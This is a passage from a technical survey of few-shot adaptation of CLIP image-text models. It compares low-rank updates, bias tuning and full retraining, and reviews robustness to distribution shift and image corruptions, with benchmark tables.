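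How the text enters the classifier matters less than how heavily it is weighted. With the penalty alone and no class names among the training examples, TASP scored 87.2% at one shot and 91.4% at sixteen, practically the same as the full method. This version closely resembles CLAP, except that its penalty strength was chosen on validation images. It scored about two points higher than CLAP with its original settings, which is a fair estimate of the accuracy CLAP loses here by using no validation data.

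Blending image means with text vectors has limits, even at the right ratio. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* found that a perfect ratio would add less than one point to a well-estimated one, while a linear probe trained on the same images did two to three points better than the blend. A blend can only move a class vector along the line between its image mean and its text vector, while a trained probe can also move it away from the classes it is confused with. Earlier training-free methods used only the final image vector, but *LE-GDA* (2026) fits a separate closed-form classifier to each of several intermediate layers.

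Prompt learning's remaining advantage over all the probes and caches is that a learned context can produce a new vector for any class name. A probe has no trained weights for a class without images, so TASP falls back on the zero-shot text vector. In the base-to-new test on the smaller PE-Core model, zero-shot accuracy on new classes was 85.8%. CoOp lowered accuracy to 81.3%, and had also lowered it on CLIP, but KgCoOp, with its penalty, raised it to 86.8%.

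## Does changing the encoders' weights work with a few images per class?

Changing the weights inside CLIP's encoders can give about the same accuracy as the better methods that leave them frozen. Some researchers change only a small set of numbers, while others retrain nearly every weight. In November 2026, Mrabah and colleagues reported that full retraining works well with a few images per class, though most of the field had for years expected it to fail. They attributed earlier failures to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

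### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, comes from work on language models. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and learns an update written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A typical matrix in ViT-B/16's image encoder measures 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 weights. At rank 2, B is 768 by 2 and A is 2 by 768, so training adjusts 3,072 numbers, about 0.5% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the zero-shot model. After training, the user adds BA to W₀ once, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

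Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, applied this to CLIP and called the method CLIP-LoRA. In every layer of both encoders, it adds rank-2 updates to the query, key and value matrices, which control how attention layers combine information from different patches or words. For ViT-B/16, this means training about 184,000 numbers. The settings are the same for every dataset and number of shots, so a user needs no validation images to choose them.

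On the 11 standard datasets with ViT-B/16, CLIP-LoRA raised average accuracy from 65.1% zero-shot to 72.5% with one image per class, 77.4% with four and 83.0% with sixteen. The closest competitor tested, the prompt-learning method PLOT++, reached 70.7%, 76.9% and 82.1%. Training on 16-shot ImageNet took PLOT++ 15.5 hours and CLIP-LoRA 50 minutes.

CLIP-LoRA's gains varied by dataset. At sixteen shots it reached 54.7% on aircraft models, eight points above PLOT++, but on Food101 it scored 84.2%, below the 86.1% that CLIP achieves with no labelled images. Zanella and Ben Ayed suggest that this drop occurred because the loss had no term to keep the model near its starting point. They also found that raising the rank sometimes lowered four-shot accuracy on ImageNet and StanfordCars, which seemed to fit the common view that training fewer parameters is safer.

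### Training a few of the existing weights

CLIPFit, introduced in *Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning via Simple Parameter-Efficient Modification* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), keeps the change small by training only two kinds of existing parameter and adding no matrices. In the text encoder, it trains the biases (constants added to a layer's output) of one linear layer per block. In the image encoder, it trains the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale and shift the values passing through the network. An extra loss term keeps the class vectors near their zero-shot positions.

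In the base-to-new test with 16 shots, CLIPFit scored 83.72% on base classes and 74.84% on new ones. Its harmonic mean was 79.03%, compared with 78.55% for the earlier MaPLe, which trains prompts in both encoders. The choice of parameters mattered, because training all the biases in the text encoder, or in both encoders, taught CLIP the base classes but could leave it with poor accuracy on new ones.

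### Retraining everything

The Transformer blocks of ViT-B/16's two encoders hold about 123 million weights, and a one-shot EuroSAT support set has ten images. That many weights can fit ten images in countless ways, most of which are useless for other images. CLIP-Adapter gave this as the reason retraining all of CLIP would fail, and Zhou and colleagues had seen it fail on ImageNet.

Mrabah and colleagues tested full retraining under the standard few-shot protocol with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam rescales each change using a running record of past gradients. Every run used a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 images and 30 passes through the support set. The table gives average accuracy over the datasets.

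| Encoder | Zero-shot | Adam, 1 shot | Adam, 4 shots | Adam, 16 shots | SGD, 1 shot | SGD, 4 shots | SGD, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.2 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 35.0 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 31.1 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.3 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 48.1 | 78.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |

After one-shot training with Adam, ViT-B/16 identified the car model correctly in 0.7% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 196 classes. It had lost nearly all its ability to tell car models apart, which is more than ordinary overfitting. AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights at each step, did no better at any of the three shrinkage strengths tested. Training the same weights on the same images with SGD raised accuracy above zero-shot at every model size and number of shots.

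### Is it better than training a few parameters?

Mrabah and colleagues also ran the smaller methods under their own protocol. These are averages for ViT-B/32:

| Method | What it trains | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Adapter | network on image vectors | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| KgCoOp | context vectors, with a penalty | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| CoOp | context vectors | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| LP++ | class weights and multipliers | 72.4 | 75.3 |
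| BitFit | all biases | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| LoRA | rank-2 updates | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| SO | a changing 0.1% of the weights | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| Full retraining with SGD | all Transformer blocks | 75.8 | 79.1 |

Full retraining ranks first, but some of the competing methods ran with settings that probably lowered their accuracy. CoOp learned a separate context for each class, and Zhou and colleagues had found that, with fewer than eight shots, this mostly does worse than a shared context. KgCoOp gained only 7 points over zero-shot CLIP at sixteen shots, but it gained 12 in Zanella and Ben Ayed's comparison, which used ViT-B/16.

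LoRA trained for few updates. Thirty passes through a one-shot EuroSAT support set amount to 30 updates, while CLIP-LoRA's original recipe uses 500. This may be why LoRA trailed SGD by 2.3 points at two shots but by only 0.7 at sixteen.

SGD's lead over CLIP-LoRA disappears when CLIP-LoRA uses its original recipe. CLIP-LoRA's published averages for ViT-B/16 are within half a point of SGD's at one and four shots and equal at sixteen. Gaps this small mean little, because zero-shot accuracy differs by a point between the two studies. MMRL, the method with learned vectors in both encoders, has a reported accuracy of 84.3% at sixteen shots, which is higher than both. I think the evidence shows that full retraining is competitive, which is a large change from the old view, but not that it is the most accurate method.

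### Why Adam failed

For a weight with gradient g and a learning rate η, the two optimisers make these changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{SGD}} = -\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{Adam}} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v, the second moment, is a running average of its square. (A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) Dividing by √v makes the steps for weights with small gradients similar in size to the steps for weights with large gradients.

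Mrabah and colleagues argue that a few images give a bad estimate of v, Adam's second moment. Using ViT-B/16 on EuroSAT, OxfordPets and DTD, they compared the second moment from one-shot support sets with the one from the full training data. Before any training, the few-shot value was too small for both encoders on all three datasets. Adam divides by the square root of v, so too small a value makes the step too large. The few-shot Adam direction was about three times as long as the full-data one.

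They then measured the length of the first update relative to that of the whole weight vector. This ratio was 82 times as large for Adam as for SGD on EuroSAT, 126 times on DTD and 213 times on OxfordPets. When they scaled Adam's learning rate so that its first step was as long as SGD's, the collapse mostly disappeared. Over six datasets and all five shot levels, Adam's mean accuracy rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, compared with 74.93% for SGD. The same correction on SigLIP, a related image-text model, raised Adam's accuracy from 38.88% to 76.60%, compared with 76.28% for SGD.

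### The optimiser or the step size?

The step size explains much more of this than the bad estimate of v does. At the first step, m is g and v is g², so m/√v is either 1 or −1, and every weight moves by about 0.0001 whether the gradient comes from ten images or ten thousand. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) uses the same property, that Adam's first update follows the gradient's sign, in its analysis of language models. With SGD, a weight whose gradient is 0.01 moves by 0.000001, a hundred times less. The factors of 82 to 213 come mainly from giving both optimisers the same learning rate, which is about the size of Adam's first step but is multiplied by the gradient in SGD.

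Matching the first step is also equivalent to choosing a lower learning rate. On the three datasets above, it would reduce Adam's rate from 0.0001 to between about 0.0000005 and 0.0000012. Adam still estimates the second moment from the same few images, yet it slightly outperforms SGD. Mrabah and colleagues report that other reductions in the learning rate also keep Adam from failing over 30 passes, as does warm-up, which raises the rate gradually at the start of training.

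They did try several learning rates in a separate one-shot test on DTD and UCF101, and SGD beat Adam at all of them. But the lowest rate was 0.00001, still about 13 times the rate that matching would give on DTD. Replacing Adam with SGD plus momentum, which keeps m but drops the division by √v, also restored accuracy. That change both removes the second moment and shrinks the steps, so the result doesn't show which of the two explains the recovery.

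Step size may also help explain why LoRA works with Adam at the same learning rate of 0.0001. Adam's first step changes the entries of B by about 0.0001, but B is multiplied by A, whose random entries are small, so the weights of a 768-by-768 matrix change by only a few millionths. LoRA therefore limits how far the weights move at first, as well as the number of trained parameters.

The Food101 results support the same conclusion. CLIP-LoRA lost accuracy after 8,000 updates at sixteen shots, while full retraining with SGD raised accuracy from 85.2% to 87.2% in fewer than 800 updates.

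Some of the evidence does concern the optimiser itself. Shampoo and SOAP, which rescale gradients in more elaborate ways, also did far worse than SGD. SOAP's update pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction compared with the full-data update, even with full-data statistics in place of its few-shot ones. A smaller step would not correct that. Adam's statistics can also matter when there is plenty of data. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026), which fine-tunes CLIP on 12 million or more samples, found a large gain from recovering Adam's running averages before the main training begins.

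The evidence that the number of weights is not to blame is stronger than the evidence that Adam is, because both optimisers train the full encoders successfully when their steps are small enough. Some overfitting remains, however. Mrabah and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the original weights to SGD's final ones. On DTD, the test loss was lowest 70% of the way along, so the last part of the change fitted the support images at the expense of others.

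### Cost, and the tests still missing

Full retraining takes about as long as LoRA, because both must pass gradients through the encoders. On 16-shot SUN397 with ViT-B/16, Mrabah and colleagues measured 20 minutes for SGD, 19 for LoRA and two for LP++. Full retraining and LoRA differ more in memory use. Weights, gradients and optimiser state take 936 MiB with SGD, 1,872 MiB with Adam and about 476 MiB with LoRA, not counting the intermediate values that training also stores. Full retraining also produces a complete set of weights to store for each task, whereas a CLIP-LoRA update takes less than a megabyte.

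The main benchmark of Mrabah and colleagues uses unaltered test images from the same datasets as the support sets. It doesn't measure accuracy on other image sources or under attack, and it has no separate test on new classes. *GLAD* (2025) similarly criticizes CLIP-LoRA's evaluation for focusing on tasks without a shift between training and test images. Neither evaluation shows that the adapted encoders resist attacks, a problem that *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses with low-rank updates.

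## Does adapted CLIP stay accurate on photographs from other sources?

Zero-shot CLIP loses much less accuracy on images from other sources than classifiers trained on ImageNet do. Adapting it with labelled ImageNet images can reduce or remove this advantage. With 16 images per class, the better methods still gain a few points of accuracy on new sources, but several popular ones do no better than careful zero-shot classification.

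### Five test sets and a baseline

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, because other groups have built test sets that share its classes but not its images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the five most common. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs whose collectors tried to repeat ImageNet's procedure. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of them. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs, also from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The A stands for "adversarial", but the photographs are unaltered. ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, rotated or seen from unusual viewpoints.

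Models that are better on ImageNet also tend to be better on these sets, so a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch may only mean that a model is better overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models. It gives the usual accuracy of such a model on the shifted set at a given ImageNet accuracy. According to Fang and colleagues, most of these models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. A typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore score about 63% on V2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69%, an effective robustness of about 6 points. A model can also raise its effective robustness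 by getting worse on ImageNet, so the figure means little unless both accuracies are reported with it.

### The advantage shrinks as labels are added

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted datasets. They then trained a linear classifier on their best model's image vectors, using the whole ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly. Among these, accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNet-V2, whose images come from nearly the same process as ImageNet's. It fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points) and ObjectNet (3.8), and also fell on ImageNet Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9).

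The same researchers also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per class. These classifiers kept part of CLIP's effective robustness, but this robustness shrank as the number of images grew and was mostly gone when they used all the data. At 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under distribution shift. This classifier did not use the class names, so the result may be too pessimistic for methods that start from CLIP's text vectors.

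### Where the advantage comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, captions, contrastive loss and use of prompts, and any of these could explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested each one separately.

To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained two ResNet-50s on these images, one with the captions and CLIP's loss and the other with class labels. Both models followed about the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

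They also tried to get CLIP's robustness without a language model. They took an encoder trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

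Changing the prompts helped no more than mixing in random guesses, which raises effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images as the cause because, in earlier work, training on a random subset of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the diversity of the images. Captions still help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images without consistent labels.

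*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) surveyed more than 200 existing models and reached a different conclusion. It counted a model as robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Only three models met both criteria, including CLIP's ViT-L/14, and all three had learned from captions. But all three also had large encoders and at least 400 million training pairs, so the survey cannot separate the effect of captions from that of the data.

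*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a later study with controlled training, gives better evidence. In it, a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and as robust as CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. The test covered only 100 classes, and the training images all came from those classes, so the study does not show that 2.4 million images would be enough for a general model. The training images came from four sources. With about 1.2 million images, a model trained on a mixture of these sources averaged 65.5% accuracy under distribution shift, while one trained on ImageNet alone averaged 50.5%, even though the ImageNet model was five points better on ordinary test images.

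This supports Fang and colleagues on captions and diversity, but the same 2023 study contradicts the idea that data is almost all that matters. The old VGG-16 and the newer VOLO-D5 were both trained only on ImageNet, but scored 19.5% and 70.7% on ImageNet-A. The study also questions whether trends among models with low accuracy can predict how better ones behave, and the caption-trained models of Fang and colleagues reached only about 31% on ImageNet. Above 400 million images, there were too few comparable models to tell whether captions help.

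### What fine-tuning on all of ImageNet does

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* that ordinary fine-tuning can reduce CLIP's accuracy on shifted data. Training the ViT-B/16 image encoder on the full ImageNet training set raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 80.7%, but average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 58.4% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 14.9 points on ImageNet-A and 13.6 on ImageNet-R.

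Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, saw the same pattern across ten shifts. Fine-tuning averaged 85% on the original test sets and 59% under shift, while a linear probe on the frozen encoder averaged 83% and 66%. They explain the difference with a simplified model, in which a matrix B turns an input x into features and a vector v turns the features into a prediction. With squared error and learning rate η, one step of training changes B by

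$$\Delta B = 2\eta \sum_i \big(y_i - v^\top B x_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term contains a training input x_i, so if a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, ΔB u = 0 and the features of inputs in that direction do not change. Training therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not of unfamiliar ones, and the same v must work for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

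A small example shows how fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the correct output for two inputs a and b is 2a + 2b, and the pre-trained encoder computes a + b. The classifier is a single number v that multiplies this feature, so v = 2 is correct for all inputs. Now suppose b is zero in all the training data. A linear probe still learns v = 2. Fine-tuning from v = 1 raises both v and the encoder's weight on a until each is √2 and their product is 2. The training error is then zero, but the encoder's weight on b is still 1, so the model predicts 2a + 1.41b instead of 2a + 2b. Stopping early doesn't help, because v stays below 2 throughout training.

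LP-FT addresses this problem by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. In the example, the probe sets v to 2, which removes all the error, so fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. Real probes leave some error, but Kumar and colleagues found that features moved 10 to 100 times less under LP-FT than under ordinary fine-tuning. Across their ten shifts, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on the original test sets and by 10 points under shift. Under their theory, ordinary fine-tuning can beat a linear probe even on the new images if the pre-trained features are poor or the shift is small.

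### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT repairs the model after fine-tuning. It takes the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and averages them, number by number:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

α is usually 0.5, and the result is a single model that classifies as fast as either original. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift, higher than the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on both measures.

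Averaging does not always work so well. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), WiSE-FT with the same encoder scored 75.1% on ImageNet-R and 47.6% on ImageNet-A, each about 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP. For averaging to help, the zero-shot model also has to be good at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved every method tested on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, the same methods did better without WiSE-FT.

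R-Adapter, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, builds this average into a small add-on. It freezes the encoders and places a trainable matrix A after each attention and feed-forward layer. Since the add-on is linear, it can be merged into the weight matrix W₀ before it, and multiplying A by α has the same effect as averaging the merged matrix with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,W_0(I + A) = W_0(I + \alpha A)$$

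A user can therefore adjust α without storing two full models. During training, R-Adapter also switches off each add-on at random a fifth of the time and keeps a running average of the add-ons' weights. In tests on ViT-B/32, scaling by α alone raised accuracy under distribution shift by 5.8 points, and randomly switching off add-ons alone raised it by 1.9, so most of the benefit comes from scaling by α, which is the same averaging as in WiSE-FT.

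The table gives the results of Kim and colleagues for ViT-B/16 after training on all of ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 50.3 | 58.2 | 47.6 | 60.3 |
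| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| R-Adapter | 82.0 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 53.9 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 64.8 |

LP-FT recovers most of the accuracy that fine-tuning loses, but it is still less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Researchers are still looking for better constraints on fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), for instance, limits changes to the function the model computes rather than to its weights, and reports accuracy gains under shift for four sizes of CLIP.

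### Sixteen images per class

Wang, Liu and Kong compared the main families of few-shot methods on ViT-B/16 in *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025). They adapted CLIP with 16 images per ImageNet class and tested it on ImageNet and four of the shifted sets, leaving out ObjectNet.

Their zero-shot baseline uses a single template and scores 66.75% on ImageNet and 57.15% under shift. Every adaptation method they tested beats it on both. But their linear probe and fine-tuning runs start from text vectors averaged over 80 templates, so a stronger zero-shot baseline would be fairer. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists one for this encoder, with 68.3% on ImageNet and 59.5% on the same four shifted sets. Much of the apparent gain under shift disappears against that baseline.

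| Method | What it changes | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one template | nothing | 66.75 | 57.15 |
| CuPL | class descriptions, without labelled images | 69.64 | 60.04 |
| CoOp | context vectors | 71.69 | 59.24 |
| MaPLe | prompts in both encoders | 71.15 | 60.42 |
| CLIP-Adapter | network on image vectors | 71.61 | 58.03 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | stored image vectors | 73.64 | 59.63 |
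| Linear probe | class weights, starting from text | 73.74 | 60.29 |
| FLYP | both encoders, with CLIP's own loss | 74.33 | 58.24 |
| Full fine-tuning | image encoder and class weights | 72.81 | 61.29 |
| Partial fine-tuning | top four blocks and class weights | 74.29 | 61.21 |

CoOp, CLIP-Adapter and FLYP all score below 59.5% under shift, so training on 16,000 labelled images improved their accuracy only on ImageNet. CuPL, which has a language model write the class descriptions and needs no labelled images, does better under shift than any of them. The linear probe does much better than the one Radford and colleagues trained, which fits the view that starting from the text vectors preserves robustness. Even so, going from 4 to 16 images per class raised the probe's accuracy by 2.3 points on ImageNet but only 0.7 under shift.

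Few-shot fine-tuning does not cause the damage that fine-tuning on the full training set did. Over the same four sets, full fine-tuning on 16 images per class averages 61.3%, compared with 53.7% for the model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. The two groups used different training recipes, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder with AdamW, which had failed for Mrabah and colleagues, but used a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundred times lower. Their success is further evidence that the earlier failures came from steps that were too large.

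Wang and colleagues recommend training only the top few blocks of the image encoder because, they say, this improves accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift. Their results support the claim for ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.1% when they trained the top two blocks and 72.8% when they trained all twelve, but accuracy under shift was 61.3% in both cases. Training fewer blocks did help under shift when they trained both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss, as FLYP does. Accuracy under shift was then 61.5% with three blocks and 58.2% with all of them.

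The remedies developed for large training sets help less with few images, partly because few-shot adaptation loses less accuracy under shift to begin with. Averaging the few-shot linear probe with the zero-shot classifier, as in WiSE-FT, raised accuracy under shift by 0.4 points but lowered it on ImageNet by 1.8. R-Adapter did better in the 16-shot test by Kim and colleagues, with 73.9% on ImageNet and an average of 62.4% on the four shifted sets. That average is 2.9 points above the zero-shot figure of 59.5% for the same four sets. Their table lists a lower zero-shot average of 58.4%, which would imply a gain of 4 points, but that average also includes ObjectNet.

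Soup-Adapters apply averaging to CLIP-Adapter. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025), each of K small networks h_j trains separately on the same support set with randomly chosen settings, and the final model uses the mean of their outputs:

$$a(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j(f)$$

Stacking the hidden units of all K adapters side by side produces one wider network, the soup, which computes the mean of their outputs. The user also doesn't have to search for the best settings. With six adapters and four images per class, the soup scored 70.9% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a point above its members' average. Its accuracy averaged 59.6% over the four shifted sets, compared with 58.7% for single adapters and 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Averaging the adapters therefore recovered the accuracy that a single adapter lost under shift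 but added almost nothing beyond that, and the soup stayed about a point below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

### Extra images and perturbed features

Wang and colleagues later added two techniques to partial fine-tuning, extra images from the web and perturbed features, and called the result SRAPF. Training has two stages. In the first, the method searches the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, for the class names and keeps up to 500 images per class. It then trains the top four blocks on these images and the support set together.

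The second stage uses only the support set. For each image, the method takes the feature vector x and changes it in ten small steps to raise the loss:

$$x^{t} = x^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t-1}, y)\big)$$

Each number in the perturbed vector may differ from its original value by at most 0.01. The model then trains on equal proportions of original and perturbed vectors. Both stages together took about four and a half hours on one graphics card.

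| Training, 16 images per class | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fine-tuning | 74.29 | 61.21 |
| with perturbed features | 74.87 | 61.83 |
| with retrieved images | 73.46 | 63.54 |
| with retrieved images, then a second stage on the support set | 75.82 | 64.16 |
| the same, with perturbed features in the second stage (SRAPF) | 76.44 | 64.38 |

Most of the gain under shift comes from the retrieved images, which add 2.3 points. Perturbing the features in the second stage adds 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift. Adding the retrieved images and the perturbation in a single stage took 20 hours and reached only 73.55% on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because many retrieved images are wrong or unevenly spread across classes. For example, a search for "lemon" also finds a lemon-coloured umbrella.

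The retrieved images helped most where a web collection is likely to have relevant examples. They raised accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.5 on ImageNet-R, but by less than half a point on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from varied training images. SRAPF trains on about 472,000 extra images, almost 30 times as many as the support set contains, so it is not a 16-shot method in the usual sense. Specialised tasks with few public images may not benefit from retrieval. Wang and colleagues chose their settings on a large labelled validation set, which they acknowledge a user often won't have.

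SRAPF has the best average in the comparison but not the best result on every dataset. DMN-ZS, a method that also stores information from test images, has a published score of 58.3% on ImageNet-A, six points higher than SRAPF's.

The perturbation step is meant to reduce overfitting. It resembles adversarial training, but Wang and colleagues report no accuracy on attacked images. The perturbation is applied to feature vectors, so its limit of 0.01 cannot be compared with a limit on pixel changes such as 4/255. Changes to pixels pass through the whole image encoder, and the training does not limit how far a small pixel change can move the feature vector.

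## How much accuracy do noise, blur and other common corruptions cost?

CLIP loses much more accuracy on corrupted images than on photographs from a new source. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 drops from about 68% on ImageNet to an average of about 44% when common corruptions are applied to the same photographs, and to about 25% when each corruption is at its strongest. Methods that adapt the model during testing recover part of this loss, but they need a steady supply of images with the same kind of corruption.

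### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Three types are noise, four are blur, three imitate weather, and five are digital changes such as lower contrast or JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The objects in the pictures stay the same, so any drop in accuracy is due to the corruption.

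Some researchers report accuracy only at severity 5, while others average it over all five levels. This choice changes CLIP's reported accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost 20 points. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses severity 5. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) averages over all levels and compares CLIP with a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives accuracy for both models, with CLIP used zero-shot.

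| Corruption | CLIP, CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | CLIP, ImageNet-C, severity 5 | CLIP, ImageNet-C, all levels | ImageNet-trained, ImageNet-C, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 37.9 | 11.2 | 39.5 | 54.1 |
| Shot noise | 41.7 | 12.5 | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.4 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 52.1 |
| Defocus blur | 71.8 | 23.4 | 42.0 | 54.3 |
| Glass blur | 40.9 | 15.2 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
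| Motion blur | 67.9 | 24.5 | 44.8 | 62.8 |
| Zoom blur | 73.6 | 22.6 | 36.6 | 55.2 |
| Snow | 73.9 | 32.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 |
| Frost | 77.4 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 59.0 |
| Fog | 70.2 | 35.9 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| Brightness | 84.5 | 54.2 | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| Contrast | 62.4 | 17.2 | 47.9 | 55.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 53.8 | 12.7 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Pixelation | 47.7 | 31.0 | 49.8 | 71.5 |
| JPEG compression | 59.4 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
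| Mean of the 15 | 61.2 | 24.5 | 43.9 | 60.1 |

CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 37.92% under the strongest Gaussian noise and 84.45% under the strongest brightness change. Averaging over severities can hide a steep fall. Accuracy under contrast corruption is only 17.2% at severity 5, but the average in the fourth column is 47.9%, which makes contrast look like one of the milder corruptions.

CLIP's robustness to new sources of photographs does not extend to these corruptions. CLIP beat the same ImageNet-trained model by 27 points on the drawings and paintings of ImageNet-R, but it does worse than that model on every type of corruption in ImageNet-C. Both models lose about 24 points on average, so CLIP isn't unusually fragile here. Wang, Jia and colleagues suspect that CLIP's web images include many that resemble the test sets from other sources but few with synthetic damage, though they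 could check this only against a subset of the training data.

A larger encoder improves accuracy on corrupted images, and ViT-L/14 scores 39.55% on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on corrupted ones. Maharana and colleagues also tested a version of SigLIP that reaches 82% on ImageNet, and it scored 35.44% on ImageNet-C. Describing the corruption in the prompt makes little difference. With ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10-C, "a blurry photo of a" gave 57.9%, a point below the plain template.

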